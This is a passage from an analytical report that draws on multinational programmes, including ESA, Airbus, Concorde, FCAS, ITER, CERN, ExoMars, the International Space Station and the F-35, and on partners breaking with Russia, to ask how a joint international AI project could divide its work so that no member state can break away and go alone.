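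Reform has moved slowly since then. In March 2026 Des Dorides and colleagues described a gradual move to awarding contracts on merit as still under consideration. ESA (2026) reported that companies at its September forum asked for simpler and faster procedures and argued over how to balance competition with scale, but it mentioned no change to the return rule. Meanwhile, Airbus, Thales and Leonardo plan to merge their satellite businesses, and Aschbacher said that ESA would take this into account in its industrial policy, according to Agence Europe's *Merger of satellite divisions of Airbus, Thales and Leonardo*. A merged company could satisfy geographic return by moving work between its own sites in several countries, though ESA would have fewer rival bids to choose from.

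Ministers still have to bargain over individual programmes. According to *The €260 Million Decision Facing Europe in Rome* (Kriening, 2026), ESA was asking them at a December 2026 meeting in Rome to move €260 million into European crew transport, which could also lead to a second launch pad for Ariane 6. Because ESA calculates returns programme by programme, moving money between programmes can also move jobs between countries.

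### Contracts by contribution in an AI project

A joint AI project that copied ESA's rule could probably recruit members and keep their funding more easily. Governments could point to domestic contracts for data centres, cooling equipment and software. But the rule would do little to stop a breakout, and in some respects it would make one easier.

Geographic return guarantees a country a certain value of work without reserving any particular part for it. Interlocking needs the reverse, with a particular part reserved for each country whatever its value. If the United States paid in proportion to its 52% of the shares in Forethought's plan, for example, American firms could expect about 52% of the work. That would probably include much of the chip design, data-centre construction and model training, leaving the member most able to go alone even better prepared to do so. The Netherlands might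 contribute 2% and be entitled to only 2% of the work, although its lithography machines are among the hardest parts of the project to replace. Under fair contribution, the Dutch government would have to pay more because ASML had no competitor.

ESA's rule also gives extra weight to advanced technology, which is meant to give every country some of the difficult work so that each develops its own skilled engineers and firms. In an AI project this would be a problem, because a defecting government would need those engineers and firms. ESA's terms for inventions would help that government too, because members can use agency-owned inventions free of charge and, as at ITER, keep their rights when they leave.

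Geographic return would do the least harm if the project applied it only to work that many countries can already do, such as buildings, power equipment and maintenance. The founding treaty could assign the essential parts by name, without promising that their value would match each member's payment. If the project applied the rule to chips or training software, it would pay for second suppliers in countries that were owed work, and each new supplier would shorten some member's rebuild time.

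## How has Airbus's division of work held together, and at what cost?

At Airbus, each large section of an aircraft normally has one maker, so the partners have avoided most of the duplication found at ITER and ESA. According to Airbus, Felix Kracht, the German engineer who organised production of the first model, the A300, insisted that the partners do each job only once and at one site. He wanted efficiency, but the result was close to interlocking, because no partner could finish an aircraft without the others.

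### Who makes what

Roger Béteille, the French engineer behind the A300, drew up the division of work in the late 1960s. France would make the cockpit, the control systems and the lower centre of the fuselage, and Germany most of the rest of the fuselage. Hawker Siddeley, a British company, would make the wings, and the Dutch would make the wings' moving parts. Spain became a full partner in 1971 and built the horizontal tailplane. The governments had already agreed in 1967 to give France and Britain 37.5% of the work each and Germany 25%, though Béteille said he chose makers for their abilities.

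The same countries still build broadly the same parts. A factory at Broughton in Wales builds the wings for most models, German plants build fuselage sections, French plants build noses and centre sections, and Spanish plants build tailplanes. Workers join the sections in Toulouse and Hamburg and, for the A320 family, also in Tianjin, China, and Mobile, Alabama.

Airbus flies most of the large parts between its European sites in Belugas, freighters with a bulging upper body that it converts from its own airliners. The largest sections of the A380, a double-decker launched in 2000, were too big for them, so they went by ship to the Bordeaux area, by barge up the Garonne and by road convoy to Toulouse. Using one large factory would avoid much of this transport expense, although Boeing, Airbus's main competitor, also flies sections of its 787 between countries.

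Airbus began as a partnership that France and West Germany agreed to create in May 1969, and it took legal form in December 1970. Its members pooled their capital but kept their own factories. According to Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation*, a history based on British and French government archives, they also gave up the right to build aircraft that competed with Airbus models. This was the commercial equivalent of promising not to break away from a joint AI project. Because each member was both an owner and a supplier, it had little reason to tell the others what its sections really cost.

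In 2001 the members turned the partnership into a single company controlling 16 factories in France, Germany, Spain and Britain, Kingsley-Jones reports. EADS, formed by a merger of French, German and Spanish firms, held 80%, and Britain's BAE Systems held 20%. One management could now compare costs and give orders across borders. BAE sold its stake in 2006, but the wing factories stayed in Britain.

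### Britain's departure and return

Britain helped start Airbus by proposing a joint airliner to France in February 1965. The Labour government hoped sharing British technology would help Britain enter the European Economic Community, but President de Gaulle blocked its entry anyway. Ministers also doubted the aircraft would sell, especially after Boeing announced a competitor. France and Germany would not promise to use Rolls-Royce engines. On 25 March 1969 the cabinet decided not to take part.

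Hawker Siddeley had by then designed most of the wing, and Lynch and Johnman report doubts that any other firm was competent to take over. Britain's former partners found it easier to fund the British firm than to replace it, so Franz-Josef Strauss, a West German minister, arranged for his government to pay 60% of the wing's development costs. In return, Hawker Siddeley agreed to supply wings at a fixed price. Airbus's own history describes the German help as a loan, on top of £35 million that Hawker Siddeley invested in machine tools.

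This is awkward evidence for interlocking, because the partners' dependence on the wing kept the wings coming but didn't keep Britain in the partnership. Britain lost its say in decisions, while its factory kept the work and Germany paid much of the bill. France and Germany had a strong reason not to cut the factory off, because doing so would have stopped their own aircraft.

Leaving also freed Britain to back a rival airliner, the BAC 3-11, which a British company could have built around British engines. The government declined to pay for it in late 1970, and the project ended. British industry was capable of building the aircraft, but cost and doubtful sales prevented this breakout.

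Britain returned in 1979 through British Aerospace, a state-owned company that had absorbed Hawker Siddeley. Boeing had offered it tempting contracts to make parts, but no role in designing future aircraft. British Aerospace instead took 20% of Airbus, a share that matched the wing work Hawker Siddeley had held for a decade. According to Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament, British equipment makers could then supply Airbus on the same terms as French and German ones. They expected to provide 7% or 8% of the equipment on the next model, the A310. Hayward writes in *A320* that the later A320 repaid the British government's launch funding several times over.

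Building the wings thus made it easier for Britain both to leave Airbus and to return. Members of an AI project could reasonably want to let a repentant partner return, but if they need its part badly enough to take it back on good terms, it has less to lose from a failed breakout.

Brexit was a second test. In 2018 and 2019 Airbus warned that it might move future investment out of Britain if the country left the European Union without a trade deal. The warning concerned future models because moving an existing wing line would have taken years. Britain left the single market at the end of 2020 with a deal that kept the trade in parts free of tariffs, and Broughton went on making wings. Shared production gave both sides a reason to limit the damage, though it did not stop British voters from choosing to leave. Few people on either side wanted to stop the supply of wings, so Brexit is weak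 evidence of what would happen if one government did.

### Concorde's treaty

Britain was able to leave Airbus in 1969 partly because it had refused to bind itself as tightly as it had for Concorde, the supersonic airliner it built with France. The Concorde treaty, which the two governments signed in November 1962, split costs and work equally and had no exit clause. British negotiators had wanted the clause left out because they feared France would withdraw.

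The Labour government that took office in Britain in October 1964 expected Concorde to lose money and tried to cancel it. Its lawyers warned that France could sue for damages at the International Court of Justice, and within months Britain agreed to carry on. Labour seriously considered withdrawing several times in the 1960s, according to Lynch and Johnman, but never did. Officials had expected the programme to cost at most £170 million. It eventually cost more than £1 billion, though inflation explains part of the rise. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines.

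The treaty worked as a commitment device. It held the British government to a promise it badly wanted to break, which Airbus's shared production had not done. But Britain was a law-abiding ally that hoped for French approval of its entry into the European Community. It had little to gain from leaving except savings, which a lawsuit could have wiped out. The threat of a lawsuit, like the debt a member owes on leaving ITER, could restrain a partner that mainly wanted to save money.

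Concorde also shows that a binding agreement can make governments warier of the next one. British ministers were determined not to repeat it, so they judged Airbus by its likely sales and insisted on chances to reconsider. The 1967 agreement covered only the first phase, with a definite commitment due a year later, and Britain used the delay to withdraw. States trapped in an early AI agreement might be equally reluctant to sign a later, more important one.

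### The A380 wiring failure

The most expensive failure of Airbus's divided production came five years after the partnership became a company. Each A380 needed about 530 kilometres of electrical wire. Technicians in Hamburg installed bundles of it in the German fuselage sections, but when the sections reached Toulouse, many of the bundles were too short to connect to the wiring in the neighbouring sections.

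Engineers in Germany and Spain were using version 4 of CATIA, a program for designing parts in three dimensions, while their colleagues in France and Britain had moved to version 5, which was largely a new program. Files lost some information when they moved between versions, and German engineers couldn't feed their wiring changes properly into the shared digital model of the aircraft. As a result, the model didn't show exactly how the wires would bend around the structure. Airlines made matters worse by ordering different cabins, each of which needed different wiring. Nobody saw the full extent of the problem until the physical sections were brought together.

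Airbus sent German technicians to Toulouse to rewire the early aircraft by hand and redesigned the wiring for later ones. In June 2005 it had announced a delay of about six months, and it added six or seven months in June 2006 and roughly another year that October. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007 instead of the first half of 2006, and airlines due to receive theirs later waited about two years longer than planned.

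EADS, by then Airbus's parent company, said the delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion between 2006 and 2010. Its shares fell by about a quarter the day after the June 2006 announcement, and the head of Airbus and the head of EADS's French side both resigned within weeks. The A380 never earned back its development costs, partly because of the wiring problems and partly because airlines had come to prefer smaller, more efficient aircraft. The delay gave airlines more time to change their minds.

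The reorganisation that followed gave the centre more power over the national sites. The Power8 plan, announced in February 2007, aimed to cut 10,000 jobs and save €2.1 billion a year from 2010. It replaced eight nationally organised centres with four that crossed borders, each responsible for a type of component such as wings or fuselages, and put all the sites on common design tools. EADS also stopped having two chief executives, one French and one German. Christian Streiff had taken over Airbus in July 2006 and left about three months later in a dispute over how much authority he would have to make such changes.

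Boeing had similar trouble with its 787, which it delivered more than three years late, partly because it had handed large sections to outside suppliers whose work arrived incomplete. Any company can let two offices use different software, but Airbus's national structure probably made that mistake easier to make and harder to correct, because each site had belonged to a separate company until 2001, and governments and unions watched for any transfer of jobs.

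Airbus repaired the damage by giving every site the same tools and a complete, current model of the aircraft. Rival states in a joint AI project would want to hide the details of their parts, both to keep partners from copying them and to protect military secrets. The more they hid, the more likely they would be to discover a mismatch only when they put the parts together.

### The A400M transport

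In 2003 Germany, France, Spain, Britain, Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg ordered 180 A400M military transport planes from Airbus for a fixed price of about €20 billion. The first was due in 2009, but France didn't receive it until August 2013.

Airbus had leaned towards a cheaper engine from Pratt & Whitney Canada, but under pressure from the governments it chose a new one from a consortium of British, French, German and Spanish companies. It was the most powerful turboprop that Western firms had built, and problems with its control software delayed the aircraft's first flight until December 2009. A proven engine maker working alone might also have struggled with an engine of that size, but Airbus took on the riskier engine because the governments wanted to share the work.

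By January 2010 Airbus was threatening to abandon the programme unless its customers paid more. The governments agreed to pay €2 billion more and to provide a further €1.5 billion that Airbus would repay from exports, and the order shrank to 170 aircraft. Ignoring inflation, the price of each plane rose from about €111 million to €129 million, or €138 million including the €1.5 billion. Airbus also lost several billion euros.

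This resembles the hold-up problem that Klein and colleagues described. The governments had waited seven years and had no other European transport of that size to buy, so Airbus could credibly threaten to stop even though the contract fixed the price. But Airbus was losing money on every plane, and its demand was more an attempt to escape a bad contract than to take advantage of the governments. Partners who can't easily replace a supplier may have to pay in either case.

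### The FCAS fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was meant to combine a new fighter with drones and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking aircraft and sensors. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, put the cost at €100 billion.

Each part of the programme had a lead company. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, led the new aircraft, with Airbus as its main partner for Germany and Spain (Airbus, 2022). The three states paid equally, and each was entitled to a third of the work. Airbus represented two of them, so it had two thirds of the work on the fighter and, according to Dassault's chief executive Éric Trappier, two thirds of the votes (DefenseMirror's *France Wants 80 Percent Share in Franco-German FCAS Fighter Project*). This left Dassault responsible for an aircraft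 whose design it could not control.

Dassault complained about this from early on. In March 2022 Trappier said he had taken his engineers off the programme until the companies agreed on how to share the next phase (Jennings, 2022). *An Update on FCAS* (Tran, 2025) reports that Dassault later asked for 51% of the work, protection for its intellectual property and clear authority over its partners. Trappier also wanted to choose subcontractors for their expertise instead of their nationality. Airbus accepted Dassault as leader but insisted that work should follow government funding, and its managers spoke of "interdependency".

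Neither side conceded enough. In December 2025 the German union IG Metall said it would no longer work with Dassault, and in February 2026 Germany's aerospace industry association called for two separate aircraft, according to Defense News (2026). In June 2026 Germany and France gave up the joint fighter, but work on the drones and the combat cloud continues.

German leaders have explained the fighter project's collapse differently. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had said that "the real issue lies in the requirements profile" (TWZ's *Franco-German Future Fighter Effort Collapses Over Irreconcilable Differences*). France wanted a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, while Germany, which has ordered American F-35s for its nuclear role, needed neither. Defence minister Boris Pistorius mainly blamed the companies. His account fits the timing better, because France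 had its requirements from the start and the three countries' military chiefs had signed a common statement of needs by early 2019. The different requirements probably made a compromise less attractive once the companies were at odds.

Two of the safeguards recommended by the theory of interlocking were present in some form. Each side lacked something the other had. The analyst Sash Tusa told Tran that German firms did not know how to develop the hottest part of a jet engine, and that buying or learning that knowledge would take money and time. France had the skills but not the money, according to the defence economist Renaud Bellais, cited in Tran's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026), although Trappier put the price of a new fighter at under €50 billion.

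The two governments had also linked the fighter, led by France, to a joint tank led by Germany, so that each depended on the other's cooperation. President Macron repeatedly warned that if the fighter failed, the tank might too. Noll (2026), in *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*, reports that the tank project is now also in trouble and that the German company Rheinmetall has been selling its own competing tank. The tank project may well fail as Macron warned, but the threat of losing it did not save the fighter.

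The safeguards failed partly because the governments did not control the companies. "At the government level, our hands were tied", Pistorius said, according to Noll. Dassault is a family-controlled company that believes it can build a fighter by itself, and sharing its designs would have helped create a competitor. Jean-Pierre Maulny, of the French think tank IRIS, argued that the two firms might have cooperated through a joint company, but that Dassault would have rejected one. If a state offers its leading AI company's work to a joint project, the company could likewise refuse.

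The timing of the split also mattered, because an agreement to divide future work binds its members much less than a factory does. The governments had budgeted €3.2 billion for the phase before the split, about 3% of the expected total, and the €5 billion phase to build and fly a prototype had not begun. No country had built a production line that would be useless without the others. Airbus was further along when Britain left, since Hawker Siddeley had already designed the wing.

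Germany is still losing time because of the split. According to Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026), Pistorius expects to choose a new direction by the end of March 2027 and has ruled out a purely German fighter. One option is to join Britain, Italy and Japan in the Global Combat Air Programme, whose aircraft is due in 2035. The other is a new European project, perhaps with Spain and Sweden's Saab, which would not finish until the early 2040s. Even with partners, a rich country with a large aerospace industry would therefore need about 15 years to rebuild, although a government at war would presumably move faster.

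Joining an existing programme would be faster, but its members need Germany less than Germany needs them. The *Financial Times* reported in November that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and that Rome and Tokyo feared delay and a smaller share of the work. *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* (Kington, 2026) reported that Italy denied this and said it fully supported German membership. No agreement had followed by early December. The quarrel between Airbus and Dassault has also spread to the Eurodrone, a surveillance drone they are building with other firms. *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project* (Singsit, 2026) reported that Trappier accused Airbus of trying to exclude Dassault from the project.

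### What would change between rivals

The four programmes divided their work in similar ways but differed in who could settle a dispute and who was paying for the result.

| Programme | Who could settle a dispute | Main customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus airliners | One company since 2001 | Airlines worldwide | Still in production; A380 about two years late |
| Concorde | Both governments, by agreement | Two national airlines | Completed at a heavy loss |
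| A400M | Airbus, under pressure from governments | Seven governments at first | First delivery about four years late |
| FCAS fighter | Nobody | Three governments | Abandoned in June 2026 |

Airbus's clearest advantage over the others is that a single company has authority over the whole design. That company could order its sites to adopt the same software, and it can tell a wing factory in Wales what a fuselage plant in Germany needs. Rival states would find this hard to copy, because whoever runs the central design office sees everything. If the office were in one member's territory and employed mostly its citizens, that member would be much closer than the others to being able to continue the project alone.

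Commercial customers also held Airbus together. Airlines order aircraft over decades and need spare parts for decades more, so a partner that left would give up steady income and could not sell a wing by itself. No single aircraft decides the competition between manufacturers, but members of an AI project might expect one model to decide theirs. *Airbus for AI* relies on the commercial incentive, which suits middle powers selling a product together but would not keep the United States and China in a joint project.

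The partners were also allies. When Britain left, West Germany could entrust the wings to a British company without fearing that London would use them to disarm it. Britain feared a French lawsuit over Concorde because it expected to obey the court. Even so, partners were often suspicious of each other. In 1967 a British minister warned that the French engine maker SNECMA might pick up technology from Airbus and exploit it alone if the project ended. Dassault had much the same worry about Airbus half a century later. Rivals would probably share less of their designs than these allies did and inspect each other's work more.

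Airbus has one working arrangement with a country outside that circle. Its factory in Tianjin has assembled A320s since 2008, with major sections coming from Europe. China gets jobs and aircraft, while Airbus keeps the design and could stop the line by withholding sections. The dependence runs mostly one way, but Airbus entered the arrangement because it wants to sell to Chinese airlines, which gives Beijing a different kind of leverage. The arrangement has not kept China from building its own competitor, the C919, which entered service in 2023 with engines from a Franco-American company. China never promised not to compete, but the result suggests that sharing assembly work is a weak restraint on a state determined to build the whole product itself.

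A joint AI project between rivals would start out like the FCAS fighter, with agreed shares and strong national companies, but with no part yet built that was useless without the others. To become like Airbus, its members would have to build their separate parts early and put them under shared management before any member was ready to go alone.

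## What happened to joint projects when the partners fell out?

The partners in Airbus and its sister projects quarrelled over money and control, but none of them wanted to harm the others. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put joint projects under much greater strain. When the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, Russian institutes were making parts for a fusion reactor in France, particle accelerators in Switzerland and Germany, and a European Mars rover, and Russia was helping to run a space station. These projects all faced the same conflict at once, so differences in what happened to them should come mainly from the projects themselves.

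In most of these joint projects, Russia's partners had to decide whether to break with it. The worry in an AI project would be the opposite, that a member leaves to race ahead. But interlocking deters this only if the remaining members will cut off a defector even when doing so hurts them, and the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives some idea of when governments are willing to do so.

### ITER

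Russia is due to pay 10% of ITER's running costs as well as its share of the construction cost, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Russia's most important component was a ring-shaped magnet for the top of the machine, nine metres across and weighing 200 tonnes, which Russian engineers had worked on for more than eight years. They meant to ship it from St Petersburg in May 2022, but Europe had closed its ports to Russian vessels, and the magnet did not leave until 1 November, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022).

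A senior ITER scientist, Leonid Khimchenko, said at the time that the reactor would not work without the magnet. He was right, but Europe could presumably have made it instead, since it was making four of the other five ring magnets in a workshop on the ITER site. That would have taken several years and a lot of money.

Officials disagreed about how much harm the shipping ban did. Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at the agency that manages Europe's contribution, expected the suspended shipments to delay the whole project, while an ITER spokesman saw "remarkably little effect" (Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022)). The spokesman had an interest in playing the problem down, but he was probably right. ITER stopped assembling the machine that year to repair its vacuum vessel, so a magnet that arrived six months late did not delay the work. Two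 years later the director-general still mentioned difficulties with shipping and administration, but said they did not affect how the project worked (AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024)).

Governments have mostly given a legal reason for keeping Russia in ITER. In June 2022 the White House announced that it would wind down research with Russian state institutions, but a spokesperson said ITER had no provision for expelling a member, Ambrose reported. In 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, also told members of the European Parliament that a country could leave only of its own accord, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

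The EU made a political choice to exempt ITER explicitly from its sanctions, though the treaty did not oblige it to make cooperation easy. Without the exemption, sanctions could have stopped Russian parts at the border and left Russia a member in name only.

Relations have since become closer. In June 2026 ITER and the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian state nuclear research centre, signed an agreement to cooperate on research and on training young scientists (ITER (2026)). Russia's science minister visited the site in July. In December the institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026).

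According to the same report, ITER gave Russia its own superconductor industry. Harici adds that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, built a plant that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year for the reactor.

### CERN and FAIR

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, broke with Russia with little difficulty. Russia was an observer rather than a member, and its institutes worked there under an agreement that renewed automatically every five years unless either side gave six months' notice (CERN). In June 2022 the laboratory's governing council said it intended to let the agreement lapse. It confirmed this in December 2023, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, almost three years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

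About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war. The laboratory used the delay to help some of them find jobs elsewhere, giving priority to those essential to running the accelerator or experiments. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Research teams passed the departing scientists' tasks and know-how to other institutions. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, thought this had worked in most cases but said "there may be exceptions where science will suffer".

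Russia had been paying 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, about 4.5% of the running costs of the experiments at CERN's main accelerator. It had also promised equipment worth 40 to 50 million francs, by CERN's estimate, for an upgrade of the accelerator. Spread over the years to 2028, the total loss is roughly 1% of CERN's annual budget of more than 1.2 billion francs. A spokesman told The Moscow Times (2024) that he expected no delay to the upgrade.

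CERN did not break with Russia completely. It kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, an international body that gets more than 80% of its money from the Russian state (Sperlich, in *CERN*). Existing work can continue, but no new projects can start. Supporters of the agreement wanted to keep a channel open, while Ukrainian physicists objected that the institute works with suppliers to the Russian military.

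FAIR, an accelerator complex under construction at Darmstadt in Germany, is the most useful comparison with ITER because its partners could not expel Russia either. Russia signed the founding convention in 2010, and Rosatom holds its shares in the company that is building the complex. FAIR says independent lawyers found no legal grounds for excluding Russia. Russia remains a shareholder but no longer supplies anything, because the project cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under EU sanctions. FAIR is buying replacements, mainly in Europe, and says all the necessary components can be made without Russia.

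The legal bar on expulsion did not protect cooperation at FAIR, plausibly because other suppliers were available. The bar alone was therefore probably not enough to protect cooperation at ITER.

### ExoMars

ESA's break with Russia over the ExoMars rover was much more expensive. The rover was to launch from Baikonur on a Russian rocket in September 2022 and land on Mars on a Russian-led platform. Both the rover and the platform were already built when ESA suspended the mission on 17 March, three weeks after the invasion. ESA later returned the platform and two Russian scientific instruments, and the rover went into storage.

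| What Russia was to supply | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Rocket | A SpaceX Falcon Heavy, which NASA is buying for a reported $175.7 million |
| Landing platform | Built in Britain by Airbus under a £150 million contract, with legs from the Spanish company Sener |
| Heaters that keep the rover warm by radioactive decay | Supplied by NASA |

NASA is also supplying the engines that will slow the lander. ESA's main replacement contract, with the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, is worth €522 million, but this also covers maintaining and upgrading Europe's own parts, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA’s Mars Rover to Launch Aboard SpaceX Falcon Heavy in 2028* (2026). The rover should now launch in late 2028 and land in 2030, six years behind schedule.

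Only part of that time went on building hardware. ESA's members took until November 2022 to decide to continue, and the main contract was not signed until April 2024. The launch will follow about four and a half years later. Spacecraft can leave for Mars economically only once every 26 months, so a small slip can delay a launch by two years. A state that had planned its exit could have saved much of the time that ESA spent deciding and negotiating.

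The replacement left ESA dependent on a different partner. European Spaceflight reports that the White House's 2027 budget request would end NASA's part in the mission, but ESA's science director had said in 2025 that Europe could reproduce the missing elements if it had to.

ExoMars shows that dependence on a partner does not always prevent a break. ESA could not fly the mission without Russia's rocket and lander, yet it broke with Russia anyway. Russia also lost its route to Mars and got back a lander with no rover to carry. But the rover could wait safely in storage, and delaying the search for signs of ancient life on Mars put no country at a disadvantage.

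### The International Space Station

The International Space Station is the nearest thing to a working interlocked project between the United States and Russia, and it could not be put in storage. It orbits about 400 kilometres up, where traces of air slow it down, and it sinks by roughly two kilometres a month unless engines raise it again. Russia has supplied most of the thrust for this, from its Zvezda module and from Progress freighters, which also bring the fuel. American solar panels produce most of the station's electricity, including some of the power used by the Russian modules. Large American gyroscopes control the station's orientation without fuel, but from time to time they reach the limit of what they can absorb, and Russian thrusters have to hold the station steady while the gyroscopes reset.

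The International Space Station would eventually fall without Russia's help, and its Russian modules rely on America for enough power and for keeping steady without burning much more fuel. The two countries depend on each other every week, and separating their halves would mean undoing more than two decades of work on cables, pipes and hatches in orbit.

The United States brought Russia into the space station project in 1993, partly to save money and partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to hostile governments. NASA paid for the first module, Zarya, which a Russian company built and launched in November 1998. Russia was to pay for Zvezda, which contained the living quarters, life support and main engines. No crew could live aboard until it arrived. The Russian government was close to bankruptcy and failed to pay the builders, so Zvezda, due in April 1998, reached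 orbit only in July 2000.

NASA tried several remedies. In 1998 it paid Russia $60 million for crew time on the station, largely to get money to the builders. It had the US Naval Research Laboratory convert an existing rocket stage into an Interim Control Module, which could have kept the station in orbit for a year or more if Zvezda never arrived. It also began work on a permanent American propulsion module. NASA expected its precautions against Russian failure to cost more than $1 billion in all. The Interim Control Module never flew, and NASA cancelled the propulsion module in 2001 when its cost grew.

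If NASA had finished the propulsion module, the agency would have been safe from another Russian delay, but Russia would have had much less leverage over the station in 2022. Members of an AI project would face the same trade-off whenever they paid for a backup.

NASA became more dependent on Russia after it retired the space shuttle in 2011. For nearly nine years, Russian Soyuz capsules were the only way for Americans to reach the station, and the price of a seat rose to about $90 million. After the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that American astronauts use a trampoline. SpaceX first carried a crew in May 2020. The United States had been flying people into space since 1961, but it needed almost a decade to regain the ability to launch its own crews, which it had given up by choice. Congress could have shortened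 that time by providing more money earlier.

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would keep the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024. The partners' agreement lets any of them withdraw with a year's notice, but Russia never gave notice. Instead, NASA and the Russian agency agreed that month to carry each other's crews, and Russia later committed to the station until 2028. The Russian threats were not very credible, since Russia had cosmonauts aboard and no other station to send them to.

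In 2026 Russians and Americans still live and work together on the International Space Station, and the other partners plan to use it until 2030. But NASA is becoming less dependent on Russia. American freighters have raised the station's orbit several times since 2022. In 2024 NASA hired SpaceX, for up to $843 million, to build the craft that will steer the station into the ocean at the end of its life, a job it had planned to give to Russian freighters. Russia plans to build its own station but has not launched any part of it.

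The station is good evidence that two hostile governments will keep cooperating when each continually needs the other and a break would endanger its own people. It is much weaker evidence about a member that could gain a lot by leaving, because neither country was in that position.

### Turkey and the F-35

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in July 2019 because Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. Turkey was one of nine countries that had paid to develop the F-35, and ten Turkish companies made parts for it. Those companies could expect up to $12 billion of work over the life of the programme, according to FlightGlobal.

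The Pentagon expected to spend $500 to $600 million on moving the work, about the price of seven F-35s, and hoped to finish by March 2020 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD*). The War Zone reported that the Pentagon asked Congress to let it use $206 million from the spare parts budget to help pay for the move, while parts shortages were already grounding aircraft.

Moving the work out of Turkey took longer. Turkish companies made 1,005 parts, including centre fuselages and cockpit displays. By the end of 2019 the Pentagon had found other makers for all of them, but 15 parts were still not being made as fast as the programme needed. The main contractor said setting up the new suppliers would take more than a year (Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule*). American officials therefore decided to keep buying from the Turkish firms until about 2022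 (BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*). By early 2021, 95% of the airframe parts and 76% of the engine parts from the new suppliers had passed their tests, according to a GAO report quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Lankford (2021). In the letter, senators called for the Pentagon to stop buying from Turkey sooner.

Turkey supplied a thousand parts to the programme, but another skilled factory could have made most of them from the same drawings. Turkey made centre fuselages, for instance, only as a second source alongside the American company Northrop Grumman. The number of parts a member supplies is therefore a poor guide to how much its partners need it.

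Turkey's dependence on the programme did not deter it either. Washington had warned for months that Turkey would lose its place and its aircraft if it took the S-400, and Turkey accepted delivery anyway. President Erdoğan may have doubted the threat, or he may have valued the missiles more than the Americans supposed, as John Marshal valued the truce that put his son at risk. Turkey's own fighter, the KAAN, first flew in February 2024, but it uses American engines, so the United States can still hold up its production.

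### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran had even less hold over its partners in Eurodif, a company set up in 1973 to enrich uranium for European power stations at a plant in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 the Shah's government took over a 10% stake through a joint French-Iranian company. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards the plant and was to receive a tenth of its output.

After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new rulers stopped their payments and cancelled most of the country's nuclear programme. They later demanded their money and their uranium. France refused to deliver the uranium, and the dispute became linked to the French hostages held in Lebanon. France began repaying the loan in 1986, and the two governments settled in 1991 for a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium.

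The plant had started up in 1979 and could run without Iran, whose partners had already spent its money. Iran could not use its share as security for the uranium it was owed, because the plant was in France.

Iran then spent about two decades learning to enrich uranium itself. It began work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, bought designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade for the first time. Iranian officials have often pointed to Eurodif as the reason they can't rely on foreign suppliers. They might have wanted their own plant anyway, but being cut off gave them a strong argument for it, much as ZTE's treatment did for officials in Beijing.

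### Why some partnerships survived

| Project | Was the partner's part on the critical path? | Time to replace it | Legal way out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Yes, the magnet | Nobody tried; the original took more than eight years | Members can leave but not expel one another | Russia stayed |
| CERN | No | Almost three years to hand over tasks | Yes, by not renewing | Cooperation ended in 2024, with no delay expected |
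| FAIR | Partly, but others could make the components | Replacement orders under way | No grounds for expulsion | Russia kept its shares and lost its contracts |
| ExoMars | Yes, rocket and lander | About six years | Yes | ESA broke with Russia and found new suppliers |
| Space station | Yes, on both sides and continually | Partial American backups since 2022 | Yes, on a year's notice | Both sides stayed |
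| F-35 | Some parts, but others could make them | About three years | Turkey objected to its removal | Production continued without Turkey |
| Eurodif | No, Iran supplied money | About 20 years for Iran to enrich at home | None that returned Iran's money | France kept the plant and repaid the loan |

The projects' legal form mattered less than officials suggested. FAIR had no more right to expel Russia than ITER did, and the space station's partners could have withdrawn, but none did. CERN's renewable agreement mainly determined when the break came. Lapenko (2026) argues in *The unpeaceful atom* that CERN and ITER differ chiefly in their governments' willingness to act. She works for DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy research organisation that wants Russia shut out, but the FAIR case supports her view that the law was not the main difference. However, CERN had much less to lose by breaking with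 Russia than ITER would have, so its governments needed less resolve.

Prestige does not explain why these projects fared differently, since CERN is at least as famous as ITER and a Mars rover is also a prestigious project to lose.

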